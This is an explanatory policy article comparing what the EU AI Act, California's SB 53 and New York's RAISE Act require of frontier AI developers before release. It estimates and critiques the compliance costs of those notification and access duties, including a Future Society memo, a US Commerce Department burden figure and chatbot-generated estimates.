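# What it costs AI developers to notify governments and give access before releasing a frontier model

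## What developers must do before release, and which developers must do it

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems, programs that answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks across many fields. Because they might also help someone mount a cyberattack or build a weapon, some governments now require developers to report information, publish documents or allow outside testing before or at release. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and following a Code of Practice is one way to meet them. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, the date given in the law firm DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

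Developers, trade groups and legislators disagree about how burdensome pre-release duties are. The burden depends largely on what the rules require and which developers they cover, and the legal texts are a better guide to both than summaries.

A notification duty requires a developer to tell an authority or the public specified facts about a model by a set time. Developers notify the public by publishing a report on a website. An access duty requires the developer to let an authority or an outside evaluator test the model, or read documents about it that the public cannot see. A notice may take a few hours to write, while giving access can occupy engineers, computing power and security staff for much longer.

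### Which developers the rules cover

All three regimes use the amount of computation in training, counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), as a rough measure of a model's capability. The EU's top tier is the "model with systemic risk", which the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* describes as a model whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP belongs in this tier, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate models on other grounds. The compute test doesn't depend on revenue, so it also covers large models from small companies.

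The two American laws set the compute threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP, and add a revenue threshold. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the full text of SB 53 in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation, defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOP. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a parent with it, so a small laboratory inside a large group counts as large.

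SB 53 requires every frontier developer to issue transparency and incident reports, whatever its revenue. Only the heavier duties are limited to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, though some summaries apply that threshold to the whole law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in 2026, has the same two tiers. It covers models that developers build, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, and it exempts accredited universities in the state for their academic research on AI.

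If a company with $50 million in revenue trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and releases it in California, New York and the EU, it falls under all three regimes, but it has only the shorter list of duties in the two states. If the model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the company has no duties under either state law but is still in the EU's top tier, with some concessions for small firms. These thresholds may change. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether the legislature should update the definitions.

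### The European Union

The EU's AI Act is binding law. It requires "providers", its word for developers that put a model on the EU market, to evaluate their models, test them adversarially (that is, try to make them misbehave), and assess and mitigate the systemic risks, according to *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text. The Code of Practice turns these broad duties into steps and dates. Signing it is optional, but the duties still apply to providers that don't sign. A provider that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised European standard must show the Commission some other adequate means of compliance, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 55*.

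According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties applied to new models from 2 August 2025, models already on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The EU postponed parts of the AI Act in July 2026, but the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that those extensions concern high-risk AI systems, a separate category.

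Notification comes first, often long before release. The European Commission's *Article 52*, which gives the text as it stood after the July 2026 amendments, requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of the day a model meets the compute threshold or the day it becomes known that it will. The second date usually matters more, because a company will normally know how much compute a training run will use before the run ends. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* points out that training on this scale takes planning and an upfront allocation of computing power. The notice needs to include only the information showing that the model meets the threshold or will meet it. A provider may attach arguments that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may reject them.

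The later steps come from the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which sets out ten commitments for developers in the top tier. Each signatory writes a safety framework describing how it identifies, tests for and limits severe risks. It must confirm the framework (obtain the required internal approvals) no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission and no later than two weeks before placing the model on the market. It then has five business days to give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The signatory reassesses the framework at least every 12 months.

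A second document, the Model Report, covers one model (or several closely related ones) and requires much more. In it, the developer must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and state the conditions under which that justification would fail. The report must also contain all evaluation results relevant to the systemic risks, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, descriptions of the safety and security measures, and an outline of how the developer intends to develop the model over the next six months. The report draws on a full risk assessment, which the developer must complete before release.

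The deadline for the report itself is more flexible. The AI Office must have access to it by the time the model goes on the market, but a signatory may deliver it up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith and the signatory provides an interim report without delay. The interim report need only contain the reasons for proceeding and any material changes to the wider risk landscape. After release, a developer must update the report at least every six months for its most capable models unless, for example, the model has not changed or a more capable one is less than a month away. If the developer deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines the original justification, it must finish the new assessment before the changed version goes on the market.

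Suppose a company new to these rules commits enough computing power on 1 March 2027 to pass 10^25 FLOP, and plans to release the model on 1 September. Its notice is due by mid-March. If it gives notice then, it must confirm its framework by mid-April, months before the model is ready. The Model Report is due on 1 September, or by 22 September with the grace period. The company never has to wait for a reply from the Commission. The only fixed interval that could delay a release is the two weeks between confirming a framework and placing the model on the market, which should rarely affect a company that already has a framework.

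#### Outside evaluators

Signatories must also bring in evaluators who do not depend on them financially or operationally and whose conclusions they do not control. These evaluators test the model as part of the risk assessment before release, and the Model Report includes any reports they produce, as far as confidentiality allows. A developer that used no such evaluators must justify the omission by showing either that it searched early for a qualified evaluator and failed to appoint one, or that the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.

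Samwald and colleagues define that comparison risk by risk. The new model must not raise any materially different risk scenarios, it may outscore the reference model on relevant benchmarks by no more than a negligible margin, and the developer must not know of any other difference that could materially increase the risk. Minor capability gains are allowed if they leave the risk materially unchanged. The reference model must itself have gone through the full process or have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. The developer must also have enough visibility into the reference model. Under the Code, a developer is presumed to have this for its own models, but for other models only if it has all the information a full assessment would need, including the model's parameters.

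A company will seldom qualify for the exception when releasing its most capable model yet, but often could when releasing a weaker model related to an earlier one. A company with no earlier model of its own will find the exception harder to use, because another company's closed model cannot serve as the reference.

Signatories have a separate duty to give access that continues after release. They must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, to its chain of thought (the intermediate reasoning text that some models produce) and to the version with the fewest safety restrictions. The "similarly safe or safer" exception applies here too. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who keep to certain conditions, and ordinarily may not delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days.

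#### Access on demand

The Commission can demand access to a developer's model whether or not the developer has signed the Code. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows this when the AI Office wants to check compliance and the documents it has obtained are insufficient, or when it wants to investigate systemic risks. The AI Office must consult the European AI Board before it evaluates a model. Either the AI Office or independent experts appointed by the Commission may then do the testing.

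Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August, access may include the model's weights (the numbers produced by training that make up the model), its source code, the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can set a minimum speed and throughput, and can require the developer to switch off logging of what the testers do. Each decision sets its own time limit, which the Commission may extend if a request gives reasons.

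A developer can release a model without an evaluation, so this power is not a licence requirement. However, the Commission may order interim measures that keep a model off the market on urgent grounds, such as a risk of serious damage to health, if it makes a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the Act. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it may also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model after release.

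The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines, including those for refusing access, at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million cap applies to companies with turnover below €500 million, so a company with €50 million in turnover could be fined up to 30% of it. Fines must be proportionate, and the Commission must take into account a developer's commitments under a code of practice.

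### California

SB 53 requires far less. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include seven items: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages it supports, its types of output, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. A developer can comply by including these items in a longer document, such as a system card. "Deployment" means making the model available to a third party, except for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating it. Giving outside testers access to a model therefore does not require a report.

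Large frontier developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Large developers must also publish a safety framework covering ten topics, review it at least once a year, and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. One topic is the use of third parties to assess risk. The developer must describe its approach, but the statute doesn't require it to hire anyone.

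Some duties apply whether or not a developer releases a model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it specifies, a large frontier developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. An incident can involve an unreleased model, because a company becomes a frontier developer when it begins training a frontier model.

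All frontier developers must also respect the law's whistleblower protections and inform the relevant employees of them, either every year or through a posted notice. Large frontier developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. It allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, in a suit that only the Attorney General can bring. A smaller frontier developer that publishes no transparency report breaks the law but faces no penalty under this clause. Employees can still sue it over retaliation.

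### New York

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 in a different form. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, the governor signed it that December and signed a negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026. The amendment repealed the original article and put in its place a text that follows SB 53 closely, down to the same seven items in the transparency report. One document can satisfy both states. An earlier version of the bill would have required large developers to retain third-party auditors, but legislators removed that duty before passage, as the government-relations firm MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes. (Illinois has an audit duty, discussed below with the companies' statements.)

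New York's law differs from California's mostly in timing and in dealings with the regulator. Frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe so. A company under both laws will in practice work to the shorter deadline. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same in both states. In New York, the regulator must agree to any departure from the three-month schedule for internal-use summaries, while in California the developer simply announces its schedule. New York also requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, whereas California requires only a description of how it "approaches" each one.

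The regulator is a new office within New York's Department of Financial Services. Large frontier developers must register with it by filing a disclosure statement, which they renew every two years and whenever ownership of the model or the information in the statement materially changes. The statement gives the company's names and addresses, three contacts and its principal owners. For a privately held company, the principal owners include everyone who holds a stake of 5% or more or held one in the previous five years. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has a current statement and has paid its share of the office's costs.

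The statute does not set the amount of the fee. The department divides the full direct and indirect cost of administering the law among large frontier developers "in pro rata shares", but the text does not specify whether shares follow revenue, number of models or something else. If the office cost $6 million a year (an invented figure) and 10 developers split it equally, each would pay $600,000. With fewer developers, each would pay more. MultiState notes that California's law has no such assessment. The New York office may also adopt rules that add reporting or publication requirements.

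The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, and the penalty for failing to pay equals the amount owed. For other violations, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for the first and up to $3 million for each later one, again only from large frontier developers.

### The duties side by side

| Duty | Kind | To whom | By when | Which developers | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
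| **EU:** notice of meeting the compute threshold | Notification | Commission | Two weeks after the model meets it or will foreseeably meet it | All providers above 10^25 FLOP | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **EU:** safety framework | Access to documents | AI Office | Confirmed within four weeks of the notice and two weeks before release; delivered within five business days of confirmation | Code signatories | Same, if the lapse also breaches the Act |
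| **EU:** Model Report | Access to documents | AI Office | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | Code signatories | Same, if the lapse also breaches the Act |
| **EU:** independent external evaluation | Access to the model | Outside evaluators | Before release | Code signatories, with two exceptions | Same, if the lapse also breaches the Act |
| **EU:** free access for evaluators | Access to the model | Outside evaluators | After release | Code signatories, unless the model is similarly safe or safer | Same, if the lapse also breaches the Act |
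| **EU:** access on demand | Access to the model | Commission or its experts | Time limit in each decision | Any provider of a general-purpose model | 3% or €15 million, as above |
| **EU:** serious incident report | Notification | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Code signatories | Same, if the lapse also breaches the Act |
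| **EU:** summaries of framework and Model Report | Publication | Public | No fixed date; only where necessary to assess or mitigate risk | Code signatories | Same, if the lapse also breaches the Act |
| **SB 53:** basic transparency report | Publication | Public | At or before deployment | All frontier developers | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
| **SB 53:** risk summaries in that report | Publication | Public | At or before deployment | Large frontier developers | $1 million per violation |
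| **SB 53:** safety framework | Publication | Public | Standing duty; yearly review; changes within 30 days | Large frontier developers | $1 million per violation |
| **SB 53:** internal-use risk summary | Notification | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on the developer's own reasonable schedule | Large frontier developers | $1 million per violation |
| **SB 53:** critical safety incident report | Notification | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to a suitable authority if danger is imminent | All frontier developers | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
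| **RAISE:** basic transparency report | Publication | Public | At or before deployment | All frontier developers | $1 million, then $3 million per violation, large developers only |
| **RAISE:** risk summaries and safety framework | Publication | Public | As under SB 53 | Large frontier developers | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| **RAISE:** internal-use risk summary | Notification | New York's new office | Every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts | Large frontier developers | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
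| **RAISE:** critical safety incident report | Notification | New York's new office | 72 hours; 24 hours to a suitable authority if danger is imminent | All frontier developers | $1 million, then $3 million per violation, large developers only |
| **RAISE:** disclosure statement and fee | Notification and payment | New York's new office | Before operating in the state; renewal every two years | Large frontier developers | $1,000 a day for not filing; an amount equal to any unpaid fee |

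Only the EU regime gives anyone outside the company a right to test a model. California and New York require publication and notification, but under the provisions above neither state's regulator can demand a model, its weights or an unpublished evaluation.

Neither state law requires a developer to have a model reviewed or approved by an official before release, and a developer may publish its transparency report on the day it deploys. A California State Assembly committee analysis, written before SB 53 passed, described the bill as a "very light-touch approach that focuses on transparency". New York does require a large developer to have a current disclosure statement in order to operate, but the statement covers the company and its owners rather than the safety of any model, and the statute sets no test that a model must pass. The US federal government's review of models is separate and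 is discussed below with the evidence on delays.

### Incremental, fixed and delay cost

The incremental cost of a duty is C₁ − C₀, where C₁ is what the developer spends with the duty in force and C₀ is what it would have spent without it. Suppose a company already publishes a system card that costs $500,000 to prepare, and SB 53 leads it to add a contact address and a legal review, which together cost $5,000. The incremental cost of the law is $5,000, even though the document that satisfies it costs $505,000.

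A fixed cost stays about the same whatever the developer's size. If outside lawyers charge $50,000 to work out which duties apply, the bill is 0.5% of revenue for a company that earns $10 million and 0.0005% for one that earns $10 billion.

Delay cost is the income or advantage a developer loses by holding back a release until it has met a duty. If a model would earn $2 million a day and the developer holds it back for five days to finish a report, the developer forgoes up to $10 million over those days. The total loss is smaller if customers buy five days later, and larger if a rival wins them over during the wait. If the model was not ready to ship anyway, the report caused no delay.

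These categories overlap. The lawyers' bill is fixed, and it is also incremental if the company would not have hired them without the law.

A complaint that a rule is burdensome should be judged by the rule's incremental cost, because money the developer would have spent anyway does not leave it worse off. This matters here because safety testing and documentation were common among the largest developers before these laws. In SB 53, the California legislature found that the major developers had already made safety frameworks a voluntary industry practice, though not all reported consistently or in enough detail. For a company that did little of this before, the same duty may require spending that is almost entirely new.

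Nobody can observe C₀ directly once a law is in force, and past behaviour is an imperfect guide to it, since a company may have started publishing frameworks partly because it expected regulation. Overlapping laws also complicate the test. If one $100,000 report satisfies both California and New York, and the company would have written no report without these laws, each law appears to cost nothing once the other is in place, even though together they cost $100,000. Charging the full sum to each law would count it twice. Where duties overlap, it is better to compare the company's costs under all the laws with its costs under none of them.

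A duty that changes nothing a developer does today can still constrain it later. Both state laws make a large developer liable for failing to comply with its own framework. A company that followed its framework voluntarily could drop an expensive test whenever it liked. Now it must first amend the framework, publish the change and justify it within 30 days, or risk a penalty. This loss of freedom is an incremental cost, but it won't appear in the company's accounts until the company wants to do less than it promised.

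## Cost estimates calculated from the text of the rules

An analyst can estimate the cost of complying with a rule from little more than its text. The analyst lists the tasks that the rule creates, assigns hours to each, multiplies the hours by a wage and adds whatever the company pays to outsiders. As a formula:

C = (h₁ × w₁) + (h₂ × w₂) + … + F

Here h₁ is the number of hours the first task takes, w₁ is the hourly wage of the people who do it, and F is total outside fees. Analysts usually judge whether C is large by dividing it by the cost of building the model.

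Suppose a rule requires an outside test that costs $25,000 and a report that takes a lawyer 50 hours and an engineer 100 hours, both at $100 an hour. Compliance then costs $40,000, which is 4% of a $1 million model and 0.04% of a $100 million model. The rule specifies only the tasks. The hours are nearly always someone's judgement, and the choice of denominator can change the percentage more than all the other inputs combined. This calculation also leaves out the cost of delay.

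### The Future Society's memo

The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, published its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) while the EU institutions were negotiating the final text of the AI Act. The analysis estimates that compliance would cost 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a model, for models trained with 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP. The group wanted binding rules and used the result to argue for stricter ones than the negotiators were then considering. It called its calculations back-of-the-envelope, but it showed its working, so a reader can redo nearly every figure.

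The group estimated the cost of complying with Article 28b, the European Parliament's draft rules for these models and the most demanding version proposed. It tried to count only costs the rules would add. Leading companies already trained their models to avoid harmful speech, for example, so it counted no cost for that. The three remaining items were extra internal evaluation, an outside evaluation, and technical documentation together with a quality management system (a company's written procedures for making sure it complies).

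For internal evaluation of a 10^24 FLOP model, The Future Society assumed five additional full-time staff for three months. Three were operations and legal officers on €200,000 a year each, and two were researchers who attack the model to find its weaknesses, on €424,906 each. The researchers' salary was the highest the group found advertised for such work, in a job posting by Anthropic. Three months of this team costs about €362,500. The group assumed that the work takes a third longer for each tenfold increase in training compute, so it would take four months at 10^25 FLOP and 5.33 months at 10^26.

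An outside evaluation has three costs. The evaluator's experts work 10 days a month at $3,000 a day, the developer assigns the equivalent of one and a half employees to help them, and the evaluator charges a flat €30,000 for support, a figure based on the cost of certifying products such as medical devices and cars. A one-month evaluation costs about €92,000. The group also assumed that some models would fail and need a second evaluation, with a probability of 10% at 10^24 FLOP, 50% at 10^25 and 90% at 10^26. For the largest models, it assumed a stricter three-month evaluation costing €215,900. With a 90% chance of a second evaluation, the expected cost is 1.9 × €215,900, or about €410,000.

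Documentation and the quality management system cost €360,000 at every size. This amount comes from the EU's 2021 impact study, which covered a different kind of AI system.

| Training compute | Internal evaluation | Outside evaluation | Documents and quality system | Total compliance | Total investment | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | €363,000 | €101,000 | €360,000 | €824,000 | €61 million | 1.34% |
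| 10^25 FLOP | €483,000 | €138,000 | €360,000 | €981,000 | €234 million | 0.42% |
| GPT-4 (about 2.1 × 10^25) | €507,000 | €161,000 | €360,000 | €1.03 million | €457 million | 0.22% |
| 10^26 FLOP | €644,000 | €410,000 | €360,000 | €1.41 million | €1,993 million | 0.07% |

The high end of the range therefore belongs to the smallest model and the low end to the largest. Compliance for the largest model costs 1.7 times as much as for the smallest, while the investment is 33 times as large. (The shares match the published ones if the compliance cost is added to the investment before dividing.)

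#### How the investment figure affects the result

To estimate the investment in GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, The Future Society priced 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips at $12,500 each. It added networking and other hardware so that the chips made up 70% of the computing budget. It then added electricity and a year of staff costs, which it set at half of OpenAI's payroll for 2022, about €41 million. It scaled the hardware and electricity costs in proportion to training compute but kept the staff cost the same for every model.

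This counts the full purchase price of a computing cluster as the cost of training one model, although a cluster can train many models and some developers rent. The group chose this method because cloud companies often could not supply enough chips at once for the largest training runs, and because it regarded the capital needed to buy chips as the real obstacle to entering the market.

Compliance makes up a larger share of the total cost if a company rents chips instead of buying them. Suppose it rents newer chips at $2 an hour and each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A training run of 10^25 FLOP then takes about 6.9 million chip-hours and costs about $14 million, compared with about €190 million for hardware in the memo. If staff and compliance costs stay the same, the compliance share rises from 0.42% to about 1.8%. It would be higher still for a laboratory with a smaller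 payroll. The 0.07% and 0.42% figures are therefore best read as shares of the money needed to set up as a frontier developer in 2023. They understate compliance as a share of what one more model costs a company that already has its chips.

#### The memo against the final rules

Article 28b never became law in that form. The 1.34% figure is for a model of 10^24 FLOP, which ordinarily falls below the final Act's top tier. For models within that tier, the memo's range is 0.07% to 0.42%.

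The Future Society's estimate includes costs for some requirements that have no close counterpart in the rules as adopted. The final Act requires a quality management system from providers of high-risk systems but not for general-purpose models as such, although the safety framework under the Code of Practice serves some of the same purposes. The rules also set no official pass mark that a model can fail, so the estimate's 50% to 90% chance of paying for a second evaluation looks too high.

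By contrast, the memo's omissions make its estimate too low. It omits the cost of the Model Report and its six-monthly updates, the yearly reassessment of the framework, incident reports, and free access for independent evaluators after release. Its figure for evaluation includes salaries but not the computing power that the tests use. It also omits the cost of reducing the risks the tests reveal and of protecting a model against theft. For a company with weak security, protection against theft might cost more than everything in the table.

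If the memo's five-person team spent a full year rather than four months on a 10^25 FLOP model, internal evaluation would cost about €1.45 million, and the total compliance cost would reach 0.8% of the investment. To reach 5%, compliance would have to cost more than €12 million, over 12 times the memo's estimate. Under the rental assumptions above, it would reach 5% at about €2.9 million. The memo's claim that compliance costs are negligible is therefore fairly safe for a company that spends hundreds of millions on a model, but much less safe for one that spends tens of millions.

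### The US Commerce Department's estimate

A US government estimate covers a narrower set of duties. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that surveys industries important to defence, proposed to collect information from AI developers every quarter (Federal Register, 2024). The proposal covered US companies and individuals that planned, within six months, to train a model with more than 10^26 operations or to acquire a very large computing cluster.

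A covered company would notify the Bureau by email. The Bureau would then send questions about the company's training plans, its ownership and protection of model weights, and the results of its safety tests. The company would have 30 days to answer, and seven days to answer any requests for clarification. A company that stopped the covered work would still have to confirm each quarter, for seven quarters, that it had nothing to report. These are notification duties, since the proposal required no new test and gave the government no access to a model.

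The Bureau estimated the burden at 5,000 hours a year across all respondents. It estimated that "between zero and 15" companies exceeded the thresholds and described them all as well-resourced technology companies. Commentators often quote a figure of 333 hours per company, which is 5,000 divided by 15 and is correct only if all 15 were covered. If five were covered, the average would be 1,000 hours. The Bureau did not break the estimate down by task, although it had already sent developers a mandatory survey on the same subjects in January 2024.

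It gave no wage either, but it planned to run the survey under an existing paperwork clearance that has one. In the supporting statement for that clearance, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *National Security and Critical Technology Assessments of the U.S. Industrial Base*, it valued respondents' time at $51.18 an hour. This was the January 2022 pay of a federal employee at the first step of grade GS-13. At that wage:

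- 5,000 hours × $51.18 = $255,900 for all respondents
- $255,900 ÷ 15 = $17,060 for each company

That wage is low for the people who would do the work. The researcher's salary in The Future Society's memo comes to about €204 an hour over a 2,080-hour working year, and at that rate 333 hours would cost about €68,000. But the 333 hours that the Bureau's estimate implied for each AI company is about 30 times the 11 hours it expected surveys under the same clearance to take on average.

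The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), a notice seeking to renew the clearance, listed 308,000 hours of work a year for respondents but an annual cost to the public of zero. This is probably because such forms count staff time separately from other spending, as the earlier supporting statement does. Companies still have to pay for those hours.

#### Objections from industry

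The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, wrote in its comments to the Bureau that the estimate of 333 hours "vastly underestimates" the time and resources involved, especially with quarterly reports. It asked for reports once or twice a year, 60 days to answer questions, and a simple confirmation when nothing had changed. CCIA cited "industry experience" and the complexity of the questions, but gave no number of hours. Its comment is evidence that companies expected more work than the Bureau did.

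*How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025), an American Enterprise Institute article, reports that the US Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet made the same complaint. It also repeats an estimate from Peko Wan, the chief executive of Pundi X, who told a trade publication that companies could face costs of $570,000 to $815,500 a year. At the Bureau's wage, that would pay for between five and eight people working full time on the reports. Pundi X makes cryptocurrency payment tools for shops, so the estimate didn't come from a company with experience of training frontier models.

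By contrast, in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2024) thought that developers would have to do little beyond sending the government an email or two every few months. But Bullock pointed out that the Bureau could ask about anything it wanted, because its questions "may not be limited to" the listed topics. The estimates probably differ so widely mainly because the hours depended on a questionnaire that the Bureau had not yet sent.

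The developers that would have had to answer it raised milder objections. According to Bullock, Anthropic asked to report twice a year and to have more time to respond, clearer definitions and secure handling of its answers. OpenAI wanted the questions standardised and limited to national security. None of the leading laboratories that commented opposed mandatory reporting itself.

#### What became of the rule

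The proposal rested on Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which immediately halted its requirements for AI developers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025). A second order that week, printed in the Federal Register (2025), required officials to review everything agencies had done under Order 14110.

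The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) did not become a final rule, and a regulatory tracker still listed it as a proposal in early 2026. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes federal AI governance since the revocation as executive and voluntary, with binding rules coming from the states and from laws for particular sectors. No company ever filed a quarterly report under the proposed rule, so the Bureau's 5,000-hour estimate and the trade groups' objections were never tested in practice.

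### Asking chatbots for a second estimate

Rinehart also tried checking the official number by asking the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as the compliance officer of a company subject to the rule and estimate the hours needed in the first year. He did the same for two new sets of California privacy rules, one on risk assessments and one on automated decisions.

For the Commerce rule, Claude's estimate was 1,140 hours, Grok's 380 and ChatGPT's 280. The table shows what these hours cost at the Bureau's wage and at $148 an hour, a market rate for cybersecurity consultants that the article uses elsewhere.

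| Source of estimate | Hours in first year | Cost at $51.18 an hour | Cost at $148 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 280 | $14,330 | $41,440 |
| Commerce Department, if 15 companies | 333 | $17,060 | $49,333 |
| Grok | 380 | $19,448 | $56,240 |
| Claude | 1,140 | $58,345 | $168,720 |

The article concludes that the chatbots "consistently predicted much higher compliance costs" than official sources. For the Commerce rule, this is true only of Claude. Grok's estimate was within 15% of the official figure, and ChatGPT's was below it. The pattern is stronger for the privacy rules. California's economists estimated 120 hours for the first year of risk assessments, while Claude and Grok estimated 400 to 580, but ChatGPT's range of 90 to 250 hours included the official number. The clearest disagreement was over later years of the privacy rules, for which all three chatbots estimated more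 work than the state did.

An analyst can compare a chatbot's list of tasks with an official one to find tasks the officials forgot. Claude's answers, for example, had detailed categories for staff training and technical evaluation. The chatbots' estimates of hours are less reliable, because no company had done the work and there were no records of how long it took. Their estimates for one rule differ by a factor of four, with nothing to indicate which is closest. Telling a model to answer as a compliance officer may also raise its estimate, since that role rewards thoroughness. More capable models would write better task lists but would have no more data on the hours.

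Rinehart took the idea from a 2024 experiment by Park and colleagues, who used language models to simulate 1,052 real people. They had interviewed each person, so they could compare the simulated answers with the real ones. Testing compliance estimates in a similar way would require interviewing companies and recording the hours they later spent. Rinehart calls all the estimates "heroic" and offers the chatbots' answers as a gut check, which seems a fair description of them.

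His doubts about official estimates have better support. In 2018 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reviewed 200 estimates of paperwork burden and found that agencies had not converted the hours into dollars in 76 of them. One estimate was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours. Agencies often relied on one analyst's judgement. These findings are a good reason to distrust the Bureau's estimate of 5,000 hours, but the errors went in both directions, so they don't show that the true figure is higher.

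For companies with models above 10^26 FLOP, the disputed sums are relatively small. Claude's estimate at the consultants' rate, $168,720, is less than 0.01% of the €2 billion that The Future Society assigned to a model of that size. The top of Wan's range is about 0.04% of that figure.

### Figures borrowed from other rules

People arguing about the AI Act often cite two much larger numbers, 17% of the cost of developing an AI system and €400,000 per system. Both go back to *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), which the European Commission ordered for its original proposal of the Act. The researchers came from the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a think tank in Brussels, and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone.

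The study estimated the time that companies would spend on five requirements for high-risk AI systems: managing training data, keeping documents and records, informing users, arranging human oversight, and making systems accurate and robust. The Act's high-risk category covers uses such as grading students or deciding who gets into a school. Legislators added separate duties for general-purpose models only after the April 2021 proposal, so the study could not have priced the notification and access duties that frontier developers now have.

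The numbers became well known through the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposed the proposal. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* claimed that the Act would also cut AI investment by almost 20%, and that a typical small or medium-sized company deploying a high-risk system would face costs of up to €400,000. CEPS published a reply that September. This is almost certainly the paper that later writers cite as Laurer and colleagues (2021), since Moritz Laurer co-authored the study.

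CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) applies the 17% only to high-risk systems, which it assumed to be 10% of all AI systems (the Commission expected 5% to 15%). Only a company that met none of the requirements already would face the full 17%. Most companies routinely check their systems' accuracy, so they would pay less. CEPS thought the Center had probably multiplied 17% by an upper estimate of all AI investment in Europe. Counting only the 10% of systems assumed to be high-risk reduces the €31 billion to about €3 billion, before any allowance for what companies already do.

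The €400,000 figure seems to combine the cost of setting up a new quality management system, which the study put at €193,000 to €330,000, with the cost of maintaining it, which the study put at €71,400 a year. The top of the range plus one year's maintenance comes to €401,400, and CEPS suspected that the Center had added the two. A company pays the full amount only if it has no quality management system, and it can use the same one for later products, so "€400,000 per system" overstates the cost for any company with more than one product.

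At about the same time, Haataja and Bryson's *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* examined the Commission's analysis and the Center's criticism of it. Like the original study, it covers organisations that provide or use AI systems under the 2021 proposal.

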